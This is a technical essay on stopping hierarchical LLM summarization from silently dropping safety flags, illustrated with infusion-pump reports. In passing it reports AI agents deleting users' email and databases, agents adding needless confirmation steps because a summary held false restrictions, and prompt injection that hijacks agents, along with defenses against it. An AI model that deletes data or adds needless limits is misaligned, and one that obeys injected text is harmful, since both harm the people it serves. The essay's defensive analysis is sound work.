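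More context did not help either, even when it included the full history of failed attempts. Giving the model a narrower task eventually worked. One prompt asked it only to break up the overloaded themes, with no mention of elegance, and a later prompt tidied the result. Meanwhile, the system summarized any batch of claims that would not fit, attached the summary to the theme and marked the theme as incomplete. The number of incomplete themes over five rounds was four, two, two, one and zero.

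A summarization tree can handle a failing node in much the same way. After perhaps three attempts, the software builds the outgoing ledger by copying In(v) unchanged. It reopens any flag whose closure failed the check and marks the node as failed, so readers above know nobody has assessed those flags at this layer. If the input was too large, the software can split the node in two and run both halves. Copying always works because it needs no model, so a designer never has to choose between stopping the run and letting it finish with flags missing.

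### Labels in information-flow control

Computer security has had a similar rule since the 1970s. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and determines what label the results of a computation should have. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A file that combines medical and financial information gets both labels, and its contents may flow only into places that also have both.

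In this example, combined data gets the union of its inputs' labels. If the labels are flag identifiers instead of "medical" and "financial", the requirement that a result have at least the labels of its inputs becomes the first condition of the no-silent-drop rule. Identifiers also avoid the weakness of a single sticky bit, because two flags with different identifiers remain two flags when combined, whereas two files labelled "medical" combine into one file with one label.

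Denning showed that if each operation is secure, so is any sequence of them. A year later, Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, built the check into a compiler. A compiler breaks a statement such as `c := a*2 + b` into a tree, with the variables at the bottom and the assignment at the top. Their method passes the labels up this tree, combines them where branches meet, and tests at the top whether the result may go into `c`. They proved it correct by induction on the program's structure, much as in the proof above. Their check can reject a harmless program, for instance because of a forbidden step that the program can never reach. The flag checker can also reject a harmless output, because it does not allow even a worthless flag to be omitted.

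*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these labels to AI agents. It describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that defends against prompt injection, where text in an email or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Ordinary code outside the model tracks the labels and checks them before the agent acts. For example, an agent that has read an untrusted email cannot then send a message to an outside address. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the benchmark it was tested on.

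*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls passing labels through a language model an open problem, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped the output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the output gets the union of their labels. *SPA* (2026), another agent security system, follows the same rule so that an attacker cannot "launder" untrusted text by having a model rewrite it. Rewriting a summary in a tree should likewise not remove a flag.

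Some researchers want to relax this. Costa and colleagues mention methods that find which inputs influenced a response, regenerate the response from those inputs alone, and give it only their labels. That makes sense for secrets, since a response can't reveal a secret that didn't influence it. It would be a serious mistake for flags, because if report 212 had no influence on the summary, the flag is the only remaining sign of what the report said.

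Labels that only accumulate also cause trouble. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive for the agent to do its work, much as flags pile up at the root. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name, and software inserts the contents when a tool needs them. A summarization tree can store full flag records the same way and show models only an identifier and a severity. Models then also never read the source text that a flag carries unchanged to the root, which could contain an injected instruction.

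### Declassification and closing

Programs sometimes have to release protected information. A password checker, for example, reveals a little about the password even when it rejects a guess. Information-flow systems therefore allow declassification, an explicit act that relaxes or removes a label.

In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), Myers and Liskov give each label an owner. In their example, Bob uses a tax program that combines his private figures with a database belonging to the firm that made the program. The finished form has both owners' labels, so at first neither can read it. The firm can remove its own label so that Bob can read the form, but it can't remove Bob's. At release, the system checks that whoever is removing a label has the owner's authority.

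When a node closes a flag, the flag checker should likewise compare the decider with the "who may decide" field and reject the closure if they don't match. In the three-child example, this would have stopped the node from closing f3 in its own name. The decider's identity should come from a login, not from text a model writes, because a model can type an engineer's name.

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release rules by what someone may release, who may release it, where in the system and when. They show that a rule covering only one of these can leave a gap. Suppose a shop's system may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number for each purchase, but no rule controls who picks the digits. An attacker can ask for different digits with each purchase and collect the whole number.

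A tree could have a similar gap if middle nodes may both close low-severity flags and lower a flag's severity. A node with no authority to close the high-severity flag about the broken latch could downgrade it and then close it. The record above prevents this by tying the authority to close a flag to its original severity rating.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, has one of the narrowest release rules. It permits a release only once, for one actor, one destination, one item of data and particular versions of its sources. The restriction to particular source versions would be useful for flags. If an engineer closes L185-1 because of a service record and the company later corrects it, software can detect that the closure rests on an outdated version and request a new decision.

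Unlike closing a flag, declassification can produce a copy without the label, so a later reader may not know that the label ever existed.

### Checking the summary as well

A model that reads a correct ledger alongside a misleading summary may still follow the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* includes a test with agents whose summaries contained restrictions that no rule supported. In one set of 256 runs, the agents asked for needless confirmation 251 times. When the researchers added the true permissions from a ledger but left the false sentence in place, the agents still asked 191 times. In a second set, the number fell from 126 to 109 out of 148, which could be chance. Correcting the false sentence removed most of the requests in every set.

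The appended record did have other effects. In the second set, the agents completed 102 of the 148 tasks instead of 32, but they broke rules in 16 runs instead of 8.

So the summary needs its own check, and ReadingMachine has the most developed one. The system divides documents into pieces of about 3,500 characters and has a model extract each claim relevant to the research questions. It then reads each whole document for arguments that span several pieces. An "orphan" is a claim that belongs to a theme but is missing from that theme's summary.

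To find orphans, the system gives a model the summary and a batch of claims, and the model lists the claims the summary represents. Any claim not on the list counts as an orphan. This is a sensible default because a claim the model overlooks causes a false alarm rather than a silent omission. A model then rewrites the summary to include the orphans.

The last of the five rounds had more orphans than the first, so the repairs did not reduce their number. Morrissey blames both the strictness of the test and the design, in which each round writes the summaries from scratch and discards the previous round's repairs. A flag restored to a summary would be just as easy to lose at the next layer.

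It is hard to tell how well the orphan search works, because nobody has measured how many claims the output lost. Staff at the charity Oxfam America found the output coherent and broadly in line with what they knew of the field, but Morrissey does not promise complete coverage. The whole run took about 14 hours and cost about $300, of which about $180 went to the search for arguments that run across a document.

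A tree can use the same method on 85 flags instead of 17,752 claims. For each high-severity flag, a second model would have to point to the sentence in the summary that represents it, and a flag without one would count as an orphan. The model should also look for sentences that contradict an open flag, and the node then has to correct those sentences.

### What the checker cannot see

The proof covers only the flags that nodes raise, so a leaf that overlooks report 212 passes the check with an empty ledger.

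The checker also cannot verify that a reason is true. It can confirm that the reason field contains text and that the cited document exists. But if the reason is "the engineer tested this pump and found no fault", it cannot confirm that the test took place.

Bad merges pass the check in the same way. Middle node 12 can wrongly record that the flags for reports 2,907 and 2,951 describe one defect and send both up with their identifiers, original words and histories intact. If an engineer then fixes the display and closes both flags, with a reason and the test results as evidence, the checker finds no problem even though the latch is still broken.

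## Merging flags that may describe the same problem

Each leaf reads only its own batch of documents, so it can't tell whether another leaf has already flagged the same problem. In the pump example, leaves 14 and 182 each raise a flag about a display that went back to its default rate. If nobody connects the two flags, an engineer may assume each describes an isolated incident and set both aside.

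But connecting flags can also hide a defect. As with the bad merge of reports 2,907 and 2,951, a node can keep every flag in the ledger and still lead an engineer to close the broken-latch flag along with the display flag.

### Why one problem produces several flags

A nurse and a hospital technician may both report one incident, and their reports may go to different leaves. Two incidents may also have the same cause. Sometimes the system itself creates the overlap, for instance when several specialists read the same report. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents search software for security flaws in parallel and find the same flaw repeatedly, because they analyse overlapping code or go over the same code more than once.

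Many flags can describe the same problem. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes from three AI scribes, which write up consultations for doctors, and verified 618 findings of error. A model then grouped findings from the same note if a single correction would resolve them. That left about 265 distinct errors, so each error appeared more than twice on average in the ungrouped list.

A single flag can also cover two problems. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of models that look for software vulnerabilities, first splits such reports into single claims and links each claim to the original report. A tree can do the same by adding a new flag for each claim and keeping the original flag.

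*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system that sorts documents into clusters and merges clusters that lead to similar answers. When it merges two clusters, it keeps only the documents whose combined distance from the two centres is no more than average. This helps to find an answer that many sources support. It would be a bad way to handle flags, because it could discard report 2,951, where the most important detail, the door that would not close, is also what sets the report apart.

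### Why no similarity threshold works for the pumps

The simplest way to group flags is to score how similar each pair is and join every pair above a threshold. Suppose the three flags read as follows:

- **Report 212:** "Infusion ended early. Someone had replaced the battery, and the screen had gone back to the default rate."
- **Report 2,907:** "Pump ran faster than set after a battery change. Display was back at the default rate."
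- **Report 2,951:** "Pump ran faster than set after a battery change. Display was correct. Door would not close."

The Jaccard index, a common similarity score, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. Reports 2,907 and 2,951 share 11 of 21 words and score 0.52. Reports 212 and 2,907, which describe the same defect, share 5 of 26 and score 0.19. Reports 212 and 2,951 share only the word "battery" and score 0.03.

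| Threshold | Pairs above it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loose (0.15) | 212 and 2,907; 2,907 and 2,951 | One group of three, with the latch inside it |
| Medium (0.40) | 2,907 and 2,951 | The two different defects together, and report 212 alone |
| Strict (0.60) | None | Three separate flags, and nobody sees that two of them agree |

No threshold gives the right answer, because the wrong pair scores higher than the right one.

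*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines AI agent systems that use similarity scores to judge whether a new text agrees with an earlier one. A writer can reverse a statement by adding or changing a word or two, but a faithful restatement usually replaces most of the words. In the paper's data, reversals had an average Jaccard score of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful restatements averaged about 0.06.

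Modern systems usually compare embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. "Screen" and "display" have similar embeddings, so this method would probably do better on report 212. But it can still miss small, decisive differences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about research grants, one saying that money "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity score was 0.96, and negating one sentence raised it to 0.98.

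### Splitting and joining software crashes

Software testers have the same problem with crashes. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and collects the ones that crash it, but many of those trigger the same bug. As a shortcut, testers often group crashes by comparing only the top few functions in each stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed.

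*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) shows how grouping crashes by the top functions on the call stack can fail. In its example, a faulty function damages a piece of text, and the program crashes two functions later. Comparing the top three functions correctly groups all the crashes from this bug. Comparing five splits them, because two different parts of the program call the faulty function. Comparing two would add crashes from any other bug that damages the text before the same last two functions run.

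They then tested the top-three version on the program cxxfilt, where they knew the true bugs from the code changes that stopped each crash. It divided 9 bugs into 595 groups, and one bug accounted for 362 traces. It also put different bugs in the same group, since about 16% of the traces occurred with more than one bug. The rarest bug had only two crashing inputs, and both had traces that also occurred with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per trace could have missed that bug.

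Language models have improved on this. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) used a model's embeddings of stack traces and error reports to group more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs. In the table, purity is high when groups don't mix bugs, and inverse purity is high when each bug's crashes stay together. Crashwalk groups crashes with identical stack traces, while DeFault and Igor compare which parts of the program ran.

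| Method | Average purity | Average inverse purity | Groups for xmllint, which had 8 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | 98% | 69% | 825 |
| GPTrace | 98% | 94% | 22 |
| DeFault | 82% | 97% | 1 |
| Igor | 78% | 83% | 4 |

The xmllint results show that a useless grouping can still score well. DeFault put every crash in one group and scored 75% on a measure that combines purity and inverse purity, compared with 68% for GPTrace. One bug had caused 79% of the crashes, so the other seven bugs had little effect on the score. An engineer who examined one crash from DeFault's group would probably have found the common bug and missed the rest.

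The right balance between merging and splitting depends on what happens after a mistake. When several groupings look about equally good, GPTrace chooses the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that a bug hidden in a group will probably turn up again in the next round of testing. For the pump maker, a hidden problem would turn up again when another patient got the wrong dose. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how many bugs models can find, accepts the opposite error. It counts one defect as several crashes if the program reaches it by different routes, because this gives stable results without anyone analysing causes. For flags, unnecessary splitting is usually the safer error, but it would keep reports 212 and 2,907 separate.

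### Merge links and the difference test

A merge link avoids part of this choice. It is a reversible note that two flags seem to describe the same problem, and each flag keeps its own words, severity, status and history. If the link turns out to be wrong, someone withdraws it with another note. The system can therefore search loosely for possible pairs and be strict about which ones it links.

First, it proposes pairs. The 85 flags form 3,570 possible pairs, few enough for a model to compare them all. At 250 tokens per record and 100 for the instructions per comparison, that takes about 2.1 million tokens. A much larger ledger needs a filter, which should look for shared details such as the pump model or the trigger as well as similar wording. The full comparison should happen at the root, because report 212 isn't combined with the other two at any lower layer.

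For each pair, the model then compares the source, mechanism, time and consequence. Suppose the pump reports also give dates and hospitals:

| | Reports 212 and 2,907 | Reports 2,907 and 2,951 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Different pumps in different hospitals | Different pumps in one hospital |
| Mechanism | Both displays went back to the default rate | One display reset; the other was correct, but the door would not close |
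| Time | Four months apart | Eight days apart |
| Consequence | Both ran too fast | Both ran too fast |
| Would one repair fix both? | Probably | No |
| Result | Link: same defect, separate events | No link: different mechanisms |

Reports 2,907 and 2,951 are closer in wording, place and time, and they have the same consequence. Only the mechanism separates them, so it has to count for more than these similarities. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs found by coding agents, gives its model judge a similar rule. Two bug records are duplicates only if a single fix resolves both because they describe the same flaw. The judge must give more weight to the described mechanism, trigger and faulty behaviour than to overlapping code, since two different bugs can occur in one function.

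For the pumps, the instruction could read: "Link two flags only if you can name one repair that would fix both. Then look for any detail in either report that the shared explanation does not account for. If you find one, or are unsure, do not link them." The correct display and the open door in report 2,951 would each prevent a link to report 2,907. *One note in three* also told its model to keep findings separate when unsure.

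The test can be wrong, because nobody knows the cause before an engineer investigates. For example, a badly moulded battery compartment might strain the latch and disturb the display's power supply. If the engineer finds this, adding a link is easy. The ledger should also record any decision not to link two flags and the reason for it, so that a later node doesn't join them without seeing the objection.

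A linked group takes the highest severity among its members. Otherwise a node could make a high-severity flag look less urgent by linking it to three low ones. *FuzzingBrain V2* similarly keeps the higher confidence score when it merges two findings. The group's severity affects only where it appears in a list. Each flag keeps its own severity and status, and closing one doesn't close the others, much as Python's exception groups keep errors separate.

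### What duplicates add

Keeping every original flag also preserves useful evidence. Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues studied the bug database of Eclipse, a widely used programming tool, in *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* (2008). Eclipse's developers had marked 27,838 reports as duplicates of 16,511 "master" reports. The usual practice was to close a duplicate and ignore its contents.

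When the researchers combined each master report with its duplicates, the average number of operating systems it mentioned rose from 1.00 to 1.63. The average number of distinct stack traces, judged by the error and the top five functions, rose from 0.24 to 0.53. They also trained a program to predict which developer would fix a bug. Its first five suggestions included the right person 56% of the time when it was also trained on the duplicates, and 51% of the time when it wasn't. The researchers acknowledge that extra information can also distract a developer, and they didn't measure whether it made repairs faster.

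Even identical text does not prove that two reports are duplicates. In the same database, fifty-five reports had the title "4.0 Porting Guide" and the same description, but developers had marked only one as a duplicate. The others were requests for different teams to do the same kind of work on different components.

### Chaining

If A resembles B and B resembles C, a program that treats similarity as transitive puts all three in one group. Each link can look reasonable even though A and C have nothing important in common. This happened under the loose threshold, which joined reports 212 and 2,951 through report 2,907.

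*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with restaurants. One record describes a Sakura Sushi in Portland, another describes a Sakura Sushi in Seattle, and a third has only the name. The third matches both because nothing in it contradicts either, so the program merges restaurants in two cities without comparing their addresses. A one-line report that "a pump ran fast after a battery change" could join the display defect to the latch defect in the same way.

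Pavani and colleagues compared three ways of forming groups. In the first, each record joins only its best match. The second groups all records connected by a chain of matches. The third starts like the first, but before merging two groups it compares up to three representatives from each, and a single contradictory pair blocks the merge. The scores combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

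| Data | Best match only | Every chain | Merge after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, bibliographic records | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| MusicBrainz, 194,000 music records | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV, 5 million records | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining worked well on Cora, where nearly all the individual matches were correct. On the two largest sets, common values connected unrelated records until the groups were useless. Checking prevented this on one of them, but on the music records it still did worse than making no further merges, because too many of the individual matches were wrong.

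Fixed rules also helped. Average purity for a set of restaurant records rose from 53% to 84% when a conflict in an identifying field, such as different phone numbers, ruled out a match. For the pumps, "display correct" and "display reset" could be such a conflict.

The strictest protection is to form a group only when every pair in it has a link. The vague one-line report could then be linked to both pump defects without merging them. But large groups become hard to complete. If the model recognizes each true pair 90% of the time, independently, a new flag has only a 19% chance of getting links to all 16 members of an existing group. The system should show partial groups to a person, who can add the missing links or leave them out.

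### One event or several

A merge link should specify whether two flags concern the same event or the same defect in separate events, because separate events show that something keeps going wrong, while repeated reports of one event show that people noticed it. Reports 212 and 2,907 concern separate events, so the ledger should show their group as "two events, two reports".

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the odds that the pump has a display defect are 1 to 99 before any report arrives, and that a report like 212 is 20 times as likely if the defect exists as if it doesn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 20.

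| Evidence | Odds of a defect | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One report | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two reports of one event | About 20 to 99 | About 17% |
| Reports of two separate events | 400 to 99 | 80% |

If a node wrongly deletes report 2,907 as a duplicate, the engineer sees a 17% chance of a defect instead of 80%. Counting two accounts of one event as separate events causes the reverse error. A second event usually raises the chance by less than this, because real reports are rarely fully independent. For example, a safety notice may lead many hospitals to look for the same fault.

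Both kinds of duplicate occur in the Eclipse database. One user, probably a tester, submitted 40 reports of the same defect within a minute. Over almost 900 days, 33 different users reported another problem, in which a tool ran out of memory. A system that keeps only the master report would show one report in each case.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) had to make this distinction for 895 posts on X about AI systems that had apparently deceived users or acted against their wishes. They first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and type of action, were at most 60 days apart and had at least slightly similar text. One resulting group contained 112 posts, all about one incident in which an AI agent deleted someone's email.

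Another group had six posts about Claude deleting data, but they described six unrelated events, including the loss of a database and of a Downloads folder. The posts could span 67 days because the 60-day limit applied to each merge, not to the whole chain. A review of all groups with at least three posts caught the mistake, and the paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for that review.

The same review may have split another group too far. It separated five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, but according to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts were about one deleted production database and two others were about one wiped codebase. The final total was 698 incidents, and groups of two posts were not reviewed.

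Software should calculate the counts from the links, so that a node can't change "two events" to "an isolated event" when it rewrites a summary. The counts should also cover more than one batch or document. In *One note in three*, the grouping rule applied only within each note, so the same mistake in two patients' notes counted as two errors.

### Duplicate reports in drug safety

VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, is probably the largest system that faces this problem. In January 2026 it held 44 million reports from 160 countries. A doctor, a patient and a drug company may all report the same case, and the duplicates can form a false cluster that looks like a new side effect. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 2.5% of reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates. The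 share was 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from published literature, so some of the reports that attract the most attention are also more likely to appear twice.

VigiBase's duplicate detector, vigiMatch, gives more weight to a match on a rare detail than on a common one. Two reports that both mention a rarely used drug are stronger evidence of a duplicate than two that both mention paracetamol. In the pump example, a match on "battery" should count for little because the word may appear in hundreds of reports. A match on the display going back to its default rate should count for more because only two reports mention it.

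What counts as rare depends on where the report comes from. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* that the older version of vigiMatch failed badly in some countries because it used worldwide frequencies. A drug that is rare worldwide may be routine in one country's health programme, and then many ordinary reports look like copies of each other. In one African country, keeping only one report from each suspected duplicate group would have removed 5,679 of 19,042 reports. A doctor checked 15 of the suspected pairs and found no duplicates.

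The new version uses each country's own frequencies, reads dates from the written account, and won't call two reports duplicates if the patient's age and sex and the dates, taken together, count against a match. It would have removed 286 of that country's reports, and 6 of 15 sampled pairs were duplicates. Across the database, the results were as follows:

| Version | Suspected pairs that were duplicates | Known duplicates it found, by test set |
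|---|---|---|
| Old, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

Even the new version is wrong about nearly half of the drug pairs it selects, although many of the wrong pairs are related in some other way. Automatic deletion at that error rate would remove many real cases, which is a strong argument for linking instead.

### When the group gets larger

The vigiMatch researchers suggest that a language model could make the final decision on difficult pairs. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* shows one way this can go wrong. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new record belonged to the same French company as a group of records already linked. They kept the new record fixed and changed only how many group members the model saw.

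Six open models wrongly accepted records of similarly named companies 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often when a group had 16 members instead of one. Mistral-Small-24B's rate rose from 0.4% to 24.1%. The rate rose by 24 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models became slightly better at telling companies apart, but most of the change came from a greater tendency to say yes. Showing one record 16 times didn't have this effect, so longer prompts alone were not the cause.

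One mistake also made the next more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a wrong one, then offered a second record from the same company as the wrong one. All six open models accepted this second record 16 to 32 points more often than they did before the replacement. So if node 12 links the latch flag to a group about displays, a second report of a broken latch will be more likely to be added to that group.

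Comparing the new record with one member at a time, and accepting it if any member matches, does not solve the problem. Three of the six models accepted even more wrong records that way, because every member is another chance for a false match. If each comparison has a 2% false-match rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a group of 16 is 28%. Requiring the record to match every member prevents a single false match from admitting it.

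The effect did not appear for Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify the company. Likewise, a flag that includes the pump model, the trigger and what the display showed should be harder to misgroup than one with only "ran fast".

### Hiding a flag in a group

Someone can deliberately hide a serious flag without deleting anything by linking it to harmless ones. For example, they could link the latch flag to 30 harmless flags about flat batteries and call the group "battery problems". The group would take the latch flag's high severity, but a reader who opened it and saw that the first five entries were about flat batteries might decide the rating was a mistake.

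The display should therefore start with the flag that sets the group's severity, in its original words. If every pair of flags in a group must be linked, hiding the latch flag this way takes 30 false links, and each must specify a repair that would fix both a flat battery and a broken latch. A second reader should check any link between flags of different severity, without seeing the rest of the group or its heading.

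The opposite trick is to reject a true link. If nobody links reports 212 and 2,907, each remains a single odd event, and a critic can't object without first noticing the connection. The root should therefore compare every pair again, including those a lower node rejected, using a different model from the one that made the first decision.

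## Closing a flag: who may do it and on what grounds

Whoever has authority over a flag can confirm it, downgrade it or close it. This decision is called adjudication. If someone closes the flag for report 2,951 by mistake, the flag's record still reaches the root, but nobody has a reason to test the latch any more.

The designer must decide which layer may close a flag, how much proof a closure needs, and whether a node may close a flag that contradicts its own summary. The designer must also decide whether the originator (the node or person that raised the flag) is told of the decision and can object. Lawmakers have faced similar choices in fields where a junior person reports a danger to a superior, and have not all made the same ones.

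### When a drug company disagrees with a doctor

In a clinical trial, the investigator is the doctor responsible for the patients at one site. The sponsor, usually a drug company, runs the trial and collects reports from every site. If a patient suffers serious harm that the drug may have caused and that is not a known effect of the drug, the sponsor must send the regulator an expedited report. The deadline is 7 days for fatal or life-threatening cases and 15 days for others.

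The EU and the United States differ on whose view of an adverse event's cause counts. Under *Safety Reporting*, Annex III of EU Regulation 536/2014, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's judgement and must send both opinions if it disagrees. CCMO's *(Serious) adverse events and SUSARs*, from the Dutch authority for medical research, adds that the sponsor may change "unrelated" to "related" but not the reverse. If nobody can settle the cause, the event counts as related to the drug.

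The US rule, in the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires an expedited report of such an event only if the sponsor judges that evidence suggests the drug caused it. *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains what happens when the sponsor and the investigator disagree.

| Investigator's view | Sponsor's view | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
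| The drug caused it | No evidence that it did | Expedited report with both opinions | No expedited report |
| The drug did not cause it | Evidence that it did | Expedited report with both opinions | Expedited report |
| Unable to say | Also unable to say | Expedited report | No expedited report |

The main argument for the US rule is that the sponsor knows more. *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, by PROMETRIKA, a firm that helps companies run trials, gives this as the reason the FDA kept the rule in its final guidance of December 2025. A doctor whose elderly patient has a stroke can't tell whether the drug was responsible, because strokes are common at that age, but the sponsor can compare stroke rates between patients who took the drug and those who didn't.

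Doctors may also be poor at recognizing new side effects. Nilsson and Basile, in *Investigator Assessment of Causality*, argue against collecting investigators' opinions on non-serious events, partly because they tend to reflect what is already known about the drug. But this tendency is a better reason to distrust a doctor who clears the drug than one who blames it, and the EU rule protects only judgements that blame it.

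The argument for the EU rule is that the doctor has examined the patient, while the sponsor has a written report and a financial interest in the drug. Some commenters on a 2010 revision of the US rule similarly argued that the person in direct contact with the patient was usually the best judge of whether an event was life-threatening, and that sponsors often had incomplete information (Federal Register, 2010). The FDA decided that an event counts as serious or life-threatening if either party thinks so. A US sponsor can therefore overrule a doctor about what caused an event, but can't downgrade an event the doctor considers serious.

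The FDA had also wanted reports to explain why the two parties disagreed about whether an event was life-threatening. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that the explanation added no value and was not always necessary.

In the pump example, leaf 185 is like the doctor because it has read report 2,951 in full. The engineer is more like the sponsor, because they have all 4,096 reports and the repair records, and can test a pump. The engineer should normally decide, for the reasons behind the US rule. But the leaf's original rating should stay beside the engineer's, as in the EU. In the US system, an event that the sponsor does not consider drug-related may reach the regulator only in a periodic report, possibly months later.

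### Why the power to dismiss did not reduce the noise

The 2010 revision was meant to reduce the number of uninformative reports sent to the FDA. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow and colleagues (2016), who worked for the FDA, reported that its cancer drug office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and that the number per drug application appeared to rise slightly after the revision. They also audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and found only 22 (14%) informative. They warned that the rest could make it harder to detect real dangers.

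According to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, an event had to be serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug to qualify, and only 38 of the 160 reports met all three criteria. More than half of the 160 described side effects already listed for the drug. Sixteen of the 38 that qualified described events that doctors would expect in such patients anyway, which leaves the 22.

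US sponsors already had the power to dismiss reports in 2015 and made little use of it, so these figures are weak support for letting superiors dismiss more. Sponsors could have avoided the most common fault without judging cause, by checking whether the side effect was on a list. Jarow and colleagues blame differences between countries' rules, the risk of legal liability and unclear thresholds. A company that has to report an event in Europe may well find it simplest to send the same report to the FDA.

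The audit covered only cancer drugs, and cancer patients often become seriously ill whether or not a drug harms them, so other fields may have less noise. But the pump maker should expect the same problem if it blames engineers for every wrong closure and never for leaving a harmless flag open, because they would then close very few flags, however much authority they had.

### Going over a superior's head

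US securities lawyers have a rule for what happens after a superior answers. It dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and it is part 205 of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main steps are:

1. A lawyer who becomes aware of credible evidence of a material violation reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive together. GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel* explains the standard, which is met when it would be unreasonable for a prudent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely.
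2. The chief legal officer looks into the evidence. On finding no violation, the officer must tell the lawyer so and explain the basis for this, according to the text of section 205.3 on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. Otherwise the officer must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately, and must tell the lawyer about that too.
3. If the response is not appropriate, the lawyer takes the evidence to the audit committee, to another committee of outside directors or to the full board, as the SEC explains in its final rule.

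Under the definition in the SEC's *SOX 17 C.F.R. 205 Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2020), whether a response is good enough depends on what the reporting lawyer reasonably believes after receiving it. The rule would be much weaker if the chief legal officer could decide this instead. The lawyer's belief must be reasonable, so a lawyer can't reject a sound answer out of stubbornness.

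A lawyer may also skip the first step if it would be futile. The Metropolitan Corporate Counsel's *Up The Ladder* (2005) gives the example of a chief legal officer who is implicated in the violation. The same article notes that lawyers may worry that bypassing that officer will damage their careers.

The duty to report a problem can pass to a supervisor. Under CustomsMobile's *Responsibilities of supervisory attorneys*, a supervising lawyer who receives a subordinate's report becomes responsible for taking it further. Under California's child-protection law, however, telling a supervisor does not satisfy the duty. Transferring the duty works only if the supervisor acts. A summarization tree doesn't need to transfer it, because software passes the flag on.

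A tree should copy the exception for implicated officers. Suppose middle node 12 has written that its batch contains no dosing faults, and leaf 185 has flagged one. To uphold the flag, node 12 would have to correct its own summary, so it should not be able to close any flag that contradicts that summary. The software should send the flag to a decider who had no part in writing the summary.

The right to an answer is harder to copy, because a leaf has usually finished running long before anyone closes its flag. The software can rerun the leaf's model with the source passage, the original flag and the reason for closing it. It should have the model check whether the reason accounts for every detail in the passage, without revealing who closed the flag or how many others agreed, since models often change their answers to match a majority. If the reason for closing the flag on report 2,951 is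 "display repaired", the model's output should point out that the display was correct all along.

An objection should reopen the flag and send it to someone other than the person who closed it. If the second person also closes it, a further objection should require new evidence or a new argument. Otherwise, the flag could go back and forth indefinitely.

### Language models as adjudicators

A language model could decide 85 flags in minutes, while an engineer would need about 28 hours. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well a model would do. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 test questions, first alone and then after two rounds of debate. Their final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenting model was right on 175 of these (25.5%).

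They then gave the debate logs to GPT-4o, a larger model, and let it overturn the majority. It was right to do so 70 times and wrong 94 times, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.37 percentage points. Always siding with the lone model would have been far worse, with 175 correct reversals and 511 wrong ones.

He and colleagues got better results from a small statistical classifier. Its inputs were measures of how the models had behaved in the debate, such as whether the lone model kept to its answer and how much support each side's reasoning received. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.71 points.

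These scores treat every wrong reversal as exactly as bad as a correct one is good. For flags, wrongly rejecting a lone warning is usually much worse than wrongly upholding one. If each lone answer were a flag, and rejecting the answer meant closing the flag, the results would look like this:

| Who decides | Flags upheld | Correct ones among them | Flags closed | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
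| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 686 | 175 (26%) |
| GPT-4o | 164 | 70 (43%) | 522 | 105 (20%) |
| Classifier | 48 | 39 (81%) | 638 | 136 (21%) |

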